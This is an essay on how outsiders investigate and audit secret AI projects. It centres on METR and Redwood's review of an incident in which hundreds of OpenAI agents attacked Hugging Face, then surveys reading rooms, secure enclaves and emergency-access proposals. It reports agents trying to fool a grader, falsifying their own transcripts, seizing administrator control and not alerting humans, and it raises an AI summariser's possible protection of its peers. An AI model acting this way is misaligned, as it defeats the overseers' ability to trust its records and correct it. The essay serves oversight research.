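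The outside investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff collected it. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. At first, safety filters on the model they used for analysis got in their way, as such filters had for Hugging Face, but OpenAI could give the investigators a version without the filters.

### What each visit changed

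The researchers began their first visit with a partial copy of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they also received the full set of about 1.2 million board entries. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. In the draft that followed, the researchers wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions.

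On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They offered to go ahead without all of it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting everything would take much longer.

During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, the researchers estimated when each action in the transcripts had happened and began to trace messages on the board to the agents that had written them. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the agents' activity.

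OpenAI had picked those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so each one looked relevant, but they didn't show how many others existed. An investigator with only the transcripts could easily have taken them for a complete record, as in the model of divided access. The researchers could measure the gap because they could compare the transcripts with the message board.

For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the transcript of every agent that a search could link to the board in that period. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. They estimate that the transcripts they received cover a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

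The additional transcripts expanded the researchers' coverage and changed their findings. They learned only on this visit that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE" in the messages, which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent. A later agent with the same name had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

According to the final account, about 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They apparently wanted mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but the researchers found no agent that tried to alert a human.

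The report appeared on August 26, four weeks after the agreement. A full security clearance takes much longer. But if the researchers had stopped after the planned two days, they would have had only a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence.

### Altered records and AI readers

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning suggests they wanted to deceive the grader rather than people. But an earlier automated search for deception missed the falsified entries, and the later one still missed some that the researchers knew about. More skilled tampering would be harder to find. The researchers think they would have seen clumsier attempts along the way if agents had gone much further, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

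The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator control of the system that held the board. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages and never saw an attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from those last days. They consider it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way.

The amount of material was a bigger problem, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the three researchers could read only a tiny part of them. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than they could check. They ran twelve automated searches of the full set of transcripts but did not have time to read much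 of the analysis from three of those searches.

The model made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) had already found that AI agents had much worse judgment and reliability than human experts.

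The model may also have lied. Other copies of it had joined an attack they knew was out of bounds, and reading about that attack might have encouraged it to protect them. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company would have had less of a conflict of interest, but OpenAI would presumably have had to show its secret transcripts to a competitor's model. The researchers were probably right to accept the risk, since they could not have covered this much material in the time they had without AI.

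The weakness affects some findings more than others. The number of agents on the board came largely from simple searches, so a few errors would not change it much. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is less secure, because it depends on the reader not finding such attempts, and the reader was inclined to be charitable.

### The model nobody could question

About 95 percent of the agents in the incident ran on an internal-only OpenAI model that the outside researchers could not use. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and had closed it to its own researchers too. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just broken into another company.

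The researchers' diagnosis was limited because nobody could rerun the same model with one thing changed, such as giving it only solvable tasks. That would have been the most direct way to answer the question OpenAI had added about the benchmark. They could show that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, but not how the model would have behaved without those tasks.

The limits on questions about training did at least as much harm. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they obeyed assignments from strangers on a message board, but questions about it were out of scope. OpenAI also removed from the public report some context about how it had trained and used the model. The transcripts were mostly enough to reconstruct the events, but the restrictions left the deeper cause unexplained, so other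 developers have only a hint about which kind of training to avoid.

### What the public could read

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact anything else that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property.

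The researchers paraphrased many of the others and marked the paraphrases so that readers could tell them apart. That is a fair compromise for most purposes, but the agents wrote in a clipped private shorthand that the researchers did not always understand. The researchers left out one passage because it was not among the thirty and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so outside experts who might have understood it never saw it.

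According to a notice at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where marked. Such a notice takes little effort and helps readers distinguish redactions that matter from those that don't. But it doesn't cover the changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone that the researchers made in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. Readers can't see those changes or judge whether they made the report gentler.

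OpenAI published its own account on the same day, drawing partly on the outside investigation. The three researchers did not see this account beforehand and had no mandate to verify it, so their involvement does not imply that they endorse it, particularly its description of what the company knew and when.

### Whether it is a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues call the investigation an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in early, showed them over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and found staff to answer their questions during an unusually busy month. When they showed that the data was incomplete, the company collected more, which delayed the report but made it more thorough. OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit if it had mainly wanted a favorable report.

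In a footnote, the three reviewers also admit to a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they were aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. This affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for telling readers, but their admission confirms that needing future invitations can influence how reviewers write their reports.

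*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked several evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about dangers from AI. These critics presumably expect investigators to exaggerate, whereas the footnote suggests pressure to be lenient. Neither suspicion shows that a particular finding is wrong. The best protection is a record that others can check, but OpenAI still holds nearly all of the record for this incident.

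### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The redactions were heavier in a report METR published on November 5, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not to investigate an accident. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

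Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason than embarrassment, since a list of what works would save rivals time. But readers have to take the central estimate largely on trust. METR still contradicted Anthropic on one point, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

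A regulator deciding whether to act may need only a trusted evaluator's conclusion. But engineers at another company who want to prevent the same accident need at least some of the evidence, so terms that let evaluators share only their conclusions would work badly for sharing the lessons of an incident.

### The argument over who controls publication

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised outside reviewers that they could publish their main conclusions unedited, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication because they were worried about their trade secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that they were especially worried that reviewers working inside one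 lab might take its secrets to another.

The ideas discussed included having staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two labs at once. A ban would reduce the risk of leaks, but it could force METR, which has assessed both companies, to choose between them. In a crisis, the ban might exclude the people with the most experience of similar failures elsewhere.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that reviewers it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new firms until they know how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and that reviewers can tell readers when it has made large cuts. In its published principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety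 assessors should test*). That request is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that attackers could still use, but much less reasonable if it describes a management failure.

Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. The Next Web reported that Anthropic is paying the firm, although Anthropic itself had said that this is not how it should work.

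### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Some evaluators want to work inside AI companies before an accident happens, because investigating afterward can't prevent it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Citing METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, it adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring of research tests supports this, since examining the model alone would not have revealed it.

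Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The program that followed, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, began in November with four organizations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
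- METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect faults such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is to help monitor and debug training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

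Transluce can ask for more access during its investigation, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In return, Transluce may tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can ask for redactions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report, so at least one group outside the company's management will know what OpenAI removed.

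Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about any such model, a restriction that would matter more after an accident. Under this rule, a finding about the model behind most of the July hacking would have gone to the committee but not to the public or other developers. The August investigators had more freedom, since they could describe what the model did, although OpenAI withheld details of its training. Assessors who already work on the premises could start investigating an incident the same day, but OpenAI would have to widen their scope and relax the publication rule before they could tell outsiders much.

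### The dispute with Apollo

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the organization's right to explain the limits of its work in public as an essential part of the deal. Apollo soon used that right when Alex Meinke, its head of research, complained in early December that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

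Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also accused Meinke of trying to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to offer more later. But the November announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, promised "selected public and unreleased models" from the first stage. If Meinke's description is accurate, even the initial access was narrower than OpenAI had announced.

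Nightingale, an AI safety research group, went further in a memo, arguing that the access was not enough to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, replied in general terms that the company had acted on safety and not only talked about it. Talks were continuing as of December 5, so OpenAI may yet widen the access. Even so, Apollo's experience shows why an agreement should specify the data as well as the questions, since both sides had publicly agreed on what Apollo would investigate and still disagreed about what it could see.

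### Staff who talk to outsiders

Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Investigators limited to a list of approved documents are unlikely to make chance discoveries like Segrè's at Oak Ridge.

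Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way, though they may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no industry standard for such work exists yet.

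The confirmation rule has some merit, because an employee may be wrong or repeating gossip. The approved list is harder to defend as a safety measure. An assessor limited to approved contacts might never have met anyone from the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May, and a worried member of that team could not have approached the assessor in confidence.

A dispute in October made such conversations look riskier. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead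 of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, they said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the three shared and what they were allowed to share. A company is entitled to dismiss people who give away secrets, and working on safety does not make every disclosure acceptable. But even if OpenAI is right, the case may make its remaining staff more careful than the rules require. An employee who is unsure whether an answer is permitted can avoid personal risk by not giving it, and the investigator will not know there was anything to ask about.

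Seen this way, OpenAI's approved list also protects the people on it, because they have written proof that the company wanted them to talk. Everyone else is probably worse off than before, since the list implies that they should keep quiet. A company that wanted candid answers after an incident could give all staff written permission to discuss only that incident, and promise not to punish honest mistakes about what the permission covers.

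### How the arrangements compare

| Outsiders | Scope | Data | Staff contact | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, six days | Seven questions about one incident | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files; no use of the main model | Nine researchers, interviewed in some depth | OpenAI could redact anything non-public; thirty raw reasoning excerpts |
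| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Whether models work against their developers and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training records and monitoring data in the announcement; actual extent in dispute | Approved employees; others only with OpenAI's involvement | Two public reports, subject to redaction; staff remarks need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models, past transcripts and safety documents | None listed in the announced terms | Editorial control, subject to redaction; nothing on internal-only models |
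| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Inner workings of models | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Plans to publish findings as the work proceeds |

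## Ways to answer investigators' questions without handing over the secret

Many disputes over access would be easier to settle if the investigator needed only an answer and not the secret. For example, someone has to search the logs to learn whether an AI agent contacted a particular server, but the outside expert may not have to read them. The expert often has secrets too, such as a victim's passwords or test questions that lose their value once a developer has seen them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect both sides' privacy.

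### Reading rooms and redacted reports

In a reading room, experts see the original documents on the project's premises and take away only notes that the project has checked. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that other industries routinely use such rooms, along with escorts and visitor screening. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) also suggests the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An AI expert could read one company's training records and agree not to advise its rivals on training for a while.

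People can still remember what they read in a reading room, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they may unintentionally carry it to another developer. Reading is also slow, so a room suits a hundred pages of incident notes better than transcripts of millions of tokens. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI could summarize material too sensitive to share. But the AI reader that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI obscured an agent's deception in one summary, so experts should be able to open the original when a summary matters.

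A redacted report reaches many more people. Brundage and colleagues would publish a shorter version and give the full one to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Readers may still guess a missing passage from the text around it.

The shortest possible report is a yes or no. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement reveals almost nothing, but the evaluator has to take it on trust.

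### Querying the model

With query access, experts send the model tasks through an interface and receive its responses. The project keeps the weights and logs everything the experts ask. This is much safer than handing out copies of the model. After Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

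A model's answers can leak secrets too. A rival can train an imitation on large numbers of them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. An expert may be able to use these to work out the model's size and parts of its design. The investigators also risk revealing what they suspect, because the project's staff can read the query log.

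Safety filters can make query access useless in a crisis, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to read its attack logs. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the providers could not check who was asking or where the logs came from. It proposes giving providers technical evidence of both, so that they can relax the filters for one task. OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops software for such exchanges, so it has a stake in the idea. But the proposal addresses the right problem, since the models could do the work.

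### Running the expert's code on the project's machines

Experts can also test secret data without seeing it, by sending the developer code to run on it. OpenMined and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried this on a language model's training data, which EleutherAI had not published. The evaluators wrote and tested their code using invented data in the same format. EleutherAI explains that the developer then reviews the code and can ask for changes. If the developer approves, the code runs on the real data and the evaluators receive only the result. The trial looked for biological risks, but its main purpose was to demonstrate the method.

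Even short results can add up to a leak. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so *k* answers can distinguish up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. Twenty answers can be enough to pick one password out of a list of a million. A reviewer who approves each test separately could miss this, so the project needs to track how much it has released over the whole investigation.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

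Whoever runs a computer can normally see the data on it, so one side usually has to trust the other. A secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor, reduces that need. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of all the software it is running.
2. Each side compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has agreed to, and sends its data in encrypted form only if the two match.
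3. The chip encrypts its working memory with a temporary key, runs the test, and releases the result to whoever the two sides have agreed may see it.
4. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key.

The side that hosts the enclave can switch it off but can't look inside. Both sides must still trust the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider not to conspire against them.

OpenMined tested an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on and running one computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was machine time.

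The first trials with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models this way. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google's weights and AVERI's prompts went into the enclave, and the model's answers came out encrypted so that only AVERI could read them.

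The protection was weaker than the name "double-blind" suggests. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. The trial also relied on Google's own services to verify the chip's signature, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of the proof that Google could not see AVERI's prompts. This was still clearly better than an ordinary interface, where the developer receives every prompt in plain text.

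Enclaves can also have faults. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the one that WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI. Eight were serious and could have let attackers get around the privacy protections, according to the firm's report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The Gemini trial fitted on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model.

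Zero-knowledge proofs could go further by letting someone prove a statement about hidden data without showing the data, for example that a particular model produced a particular answer. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools promising but say they need to become more efficient for large computations. The US government is interested too. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a research agreement between the federal AI testing center and OpenMined.

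Neither technique can show that the project supplied all the relevant data. The transcripts OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood left out most of the agents' activity. An enclave could have searched them correctly and would still have produced a misleading answer.

### The nuclear classifier

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, found a less technical way to work with Anthropic. In April 2024 it began testing whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment. Anthropic then wanted a classifier, a program to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power plants or medicine. But the NNSA could not reveal everything it knew about weapons, and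 Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, classified at a level Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, then used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the classifier. This let them test it without the NNSA having to read real conversations or Anthropic seeing the classified knowledge behind the warning signs.

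The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that just over a quarter of the prompts were harmless, or about 80 in a set of 300. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 percent. Real conversations are overwhelmingly harmless, so even a low rate would produce many false alarms. In actual use, the classifier flagged some innocent conversations about news from the Middle East, although a second tool that reviewed several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

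An agency could use the same approach after an incident on a classified network. If a model left an important note out of its summary of a target file, the agency could invent a file with the same structure and give it to the developer. If the model made the same mistake on the invented file, the developer's uncleared engineers could study it. If it did not, the cause might be a detail the agency had changed, and someone with clearance would have to look at the original.

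### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels. They designed these for tests of dangerous abilities, not for accident investigations.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its written reasoning, and try versions from different points in training or without safety training | System prompt, broad training topics, list of safeguards | Dangerous answers, material for an imitation |
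| AL2 | Also train it further and see log-probabilities | Also tool settings and detailed internal test methods | Clues to its size and design |
| AL3 | Also see and change its internal workings | Also the contents of its training data and full internal test reports | Enough to rebuild parts of it, possibly the weights |

They think companies could offer AL2 now. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the deepest level of model access on a closed model, though Goodfire's work at OpenAI since November may come close. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is far too long for the early days of an incident.

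Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that describe how far anyone should rely on outsiders' conclusions. These are separate from access levels, which describe what the outsiders may see.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, obvious gaps in safeguards | Anything the company hides |
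| AAL-2 | Months | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems they did not sample, skilled fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. Their rough cost estimates range from $300,000 for the cheapest AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4.

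The METR and Redwood investigation doesn't fit either scale well. It was shorter than an AAL-1 audit, and the researchers could not query the main model, which even AL1 would allow. But they read more than a thousand transcripts of the incident, a type of record that Charnock's lists don't include. Those transcripts may be more useful to an investigator than deep access to the model.

### Which access answers which question

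To find out whether a particular model was responsible, investigators mainly need to match traces from the victim with the project's logs. A secure enclave could compare the two and release only the matches. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had suspected a link, they could have checked for one this way without showing each other the rest of their records.

Reproducing the behavior can depend on the agent's tools as well as the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that gives generic advice whenever a request limit keeps it from seeing the customer's order history. Someone who queried only the model would never see this fault. AL1 may be enough for common behavior, but investigators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 runs. With the log-probabilities available at AL2, they can sometimes estimate how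 often it happens from fewer runs.

Finding the cause in training is harder, but investigators can use AL1 to narrow the search because it includes versions saved during training. If one version behaves well and a later one does not, something between them probably caused the change. By testing the middle version each time, an investigator could find the interval among 32 in five rounds, provided that the behavior stayed once it appeared. The project would then have to open only the training records from that interval. Explaining the change would probably still require the detailed training information that comes with AL3.

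Investigators can't establish in a single visit whether the behavior is still happening. AAL-2 includes checks that the model under audit is the one in use, while AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring and an account of how the company uses its computing power. Computing records that track only large runs could miss a lightly used model, like the one OpenAI overlooked in July, so investigators would also need a complete list of models.

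### When nobody knows what to ask

Most of these methods require a precise question, and early in a diagnosis investigators often don't have one yet. For example, a search of OpenAI's transcripts for Hugging Face's server names would have found the attack, but would not have revealed that agents had altered their own transcripts.

Remote tests make this worse because experts write them using data invented by the project's staff. The staff work from what they already know, so the data won't contain an oddity they haven't noticed. Approval also takes time. At the pace of the 2024 trial, 50 questions in a row would take more than 23 hours of joint calls for less than one hour of computing. Investigators under that pressure would probably ask about what they already suspected.

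A reading room is better for this stage because people can browse and follow up anything that looks strange. A project could read in one or two experts to look through the raw records and work out what to ask, though they would still learn real secrets. A larger group could then test their ideas through queries or remote code.

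## An emergency access plan for a secret AI project

A project that wants one or two outside experts to read its raw records after an incident has to decide who they will be, which records they may read and who can grant them access. Managers who wait until an incident to decide will probably spend the first days arguing. Several published proposals would settle some of these questions in advance, though most have wider aims than incident response.

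### What the main proposals would reveal

Daniel Kokotajlo would open secret projects the furthest. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that a company will build the first AGI (AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) and keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger systems. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the AGI can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He expects the White House to admit few outside experts because each one might leak information.

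Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and a safety case, which is a written argument for why the project is not endangering the public. Anyone could criticize the safety case, and employees would not need permission to do so. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model a company still uses internally.

If one researcher in a thousand leaked each year, ten thousand researchers would produce about ten leaks a year, so a company would have to treat whatever they could see as public. Criminals and hostile governments would learn what the models can do, and a few account holders might collect the models' answers to train an imitation model. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks China's government will find out anyway. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than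 Congress did. This is a good reply to the concern about rival states, but it is weaker for criminals, who don't have spies in AI laboratories.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies publish summaries of what their internal models do, how long the models work without human direction and roughly how many employees can use them. Companies would give the details only to regulators and trusted outsiders, because a full public description of the safeguards could help a rival or a misaligned model get around them.

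*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers the fullest proposal for the first hours of an emergency, in this case at a government program. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated contact, who would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a civilian board of technical experts would have the final word. Congress would make the board's decisions binding and give board members the same access as on-site contractors. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from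 nine and a half hours to less than one.

A spy or a disgruntled employee could invent a danger and use the same power to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that requiring senior approval after an hour limits the damage. She also considers letting staff request a pause but not order one, but warns that this could be too slow if a system can get out of control within hours.

METR published its own proposal on July 28, the day before its researchers started work at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every case of agents acting against human intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The investigators would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the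 training data for similar behavior. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower reports first. The proposal would fill a gap that Ezell and colleagues noticed in a draft of the EU's code of practice, which called for root-cause analysis before the EU had explained how to do one.

Training data is among the things a company most wants to hide, and outside investigators can be hacked. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to some public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators can reduce this risk by running their searches on the company's own computers. Outsiders can also improve security. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring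 and found several new weaknesses.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) outlines a law that would require every frontier company to accept embedded assessors. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the assessors would have "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive facts with assessors or regulators. Each assessor would be another insider who may later advise a competitor. But access to safety practices and risk controls need not include the ability to copy weights, and Amodei also wants stronger protection for weights and training secrets.

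A legal right would matter most when the company dislikes what the assessors find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact any part of a METR review published in October. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they expect different terms in future. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

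The Decoder reports that under an earlier framework from Anthropic, evaluators could have no financial ties to the company they evaluate, and a rating and assignment system would keep companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious security incident, which is far too long for containment.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is in effect but voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an invitation to companies to police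 themselves. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, while minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

An auditing firm that served several of these companies would be an attractive target for spies, but an auditor can check most controls without seeing weights or training methods. Auditors can also check before an emergency whether a company has a workable plan, though someone else will have to carry it out.

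| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | Who would learn it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Safety case, test scores, the models' behavior | The public; ten thousand researchers for model access | Continuously |
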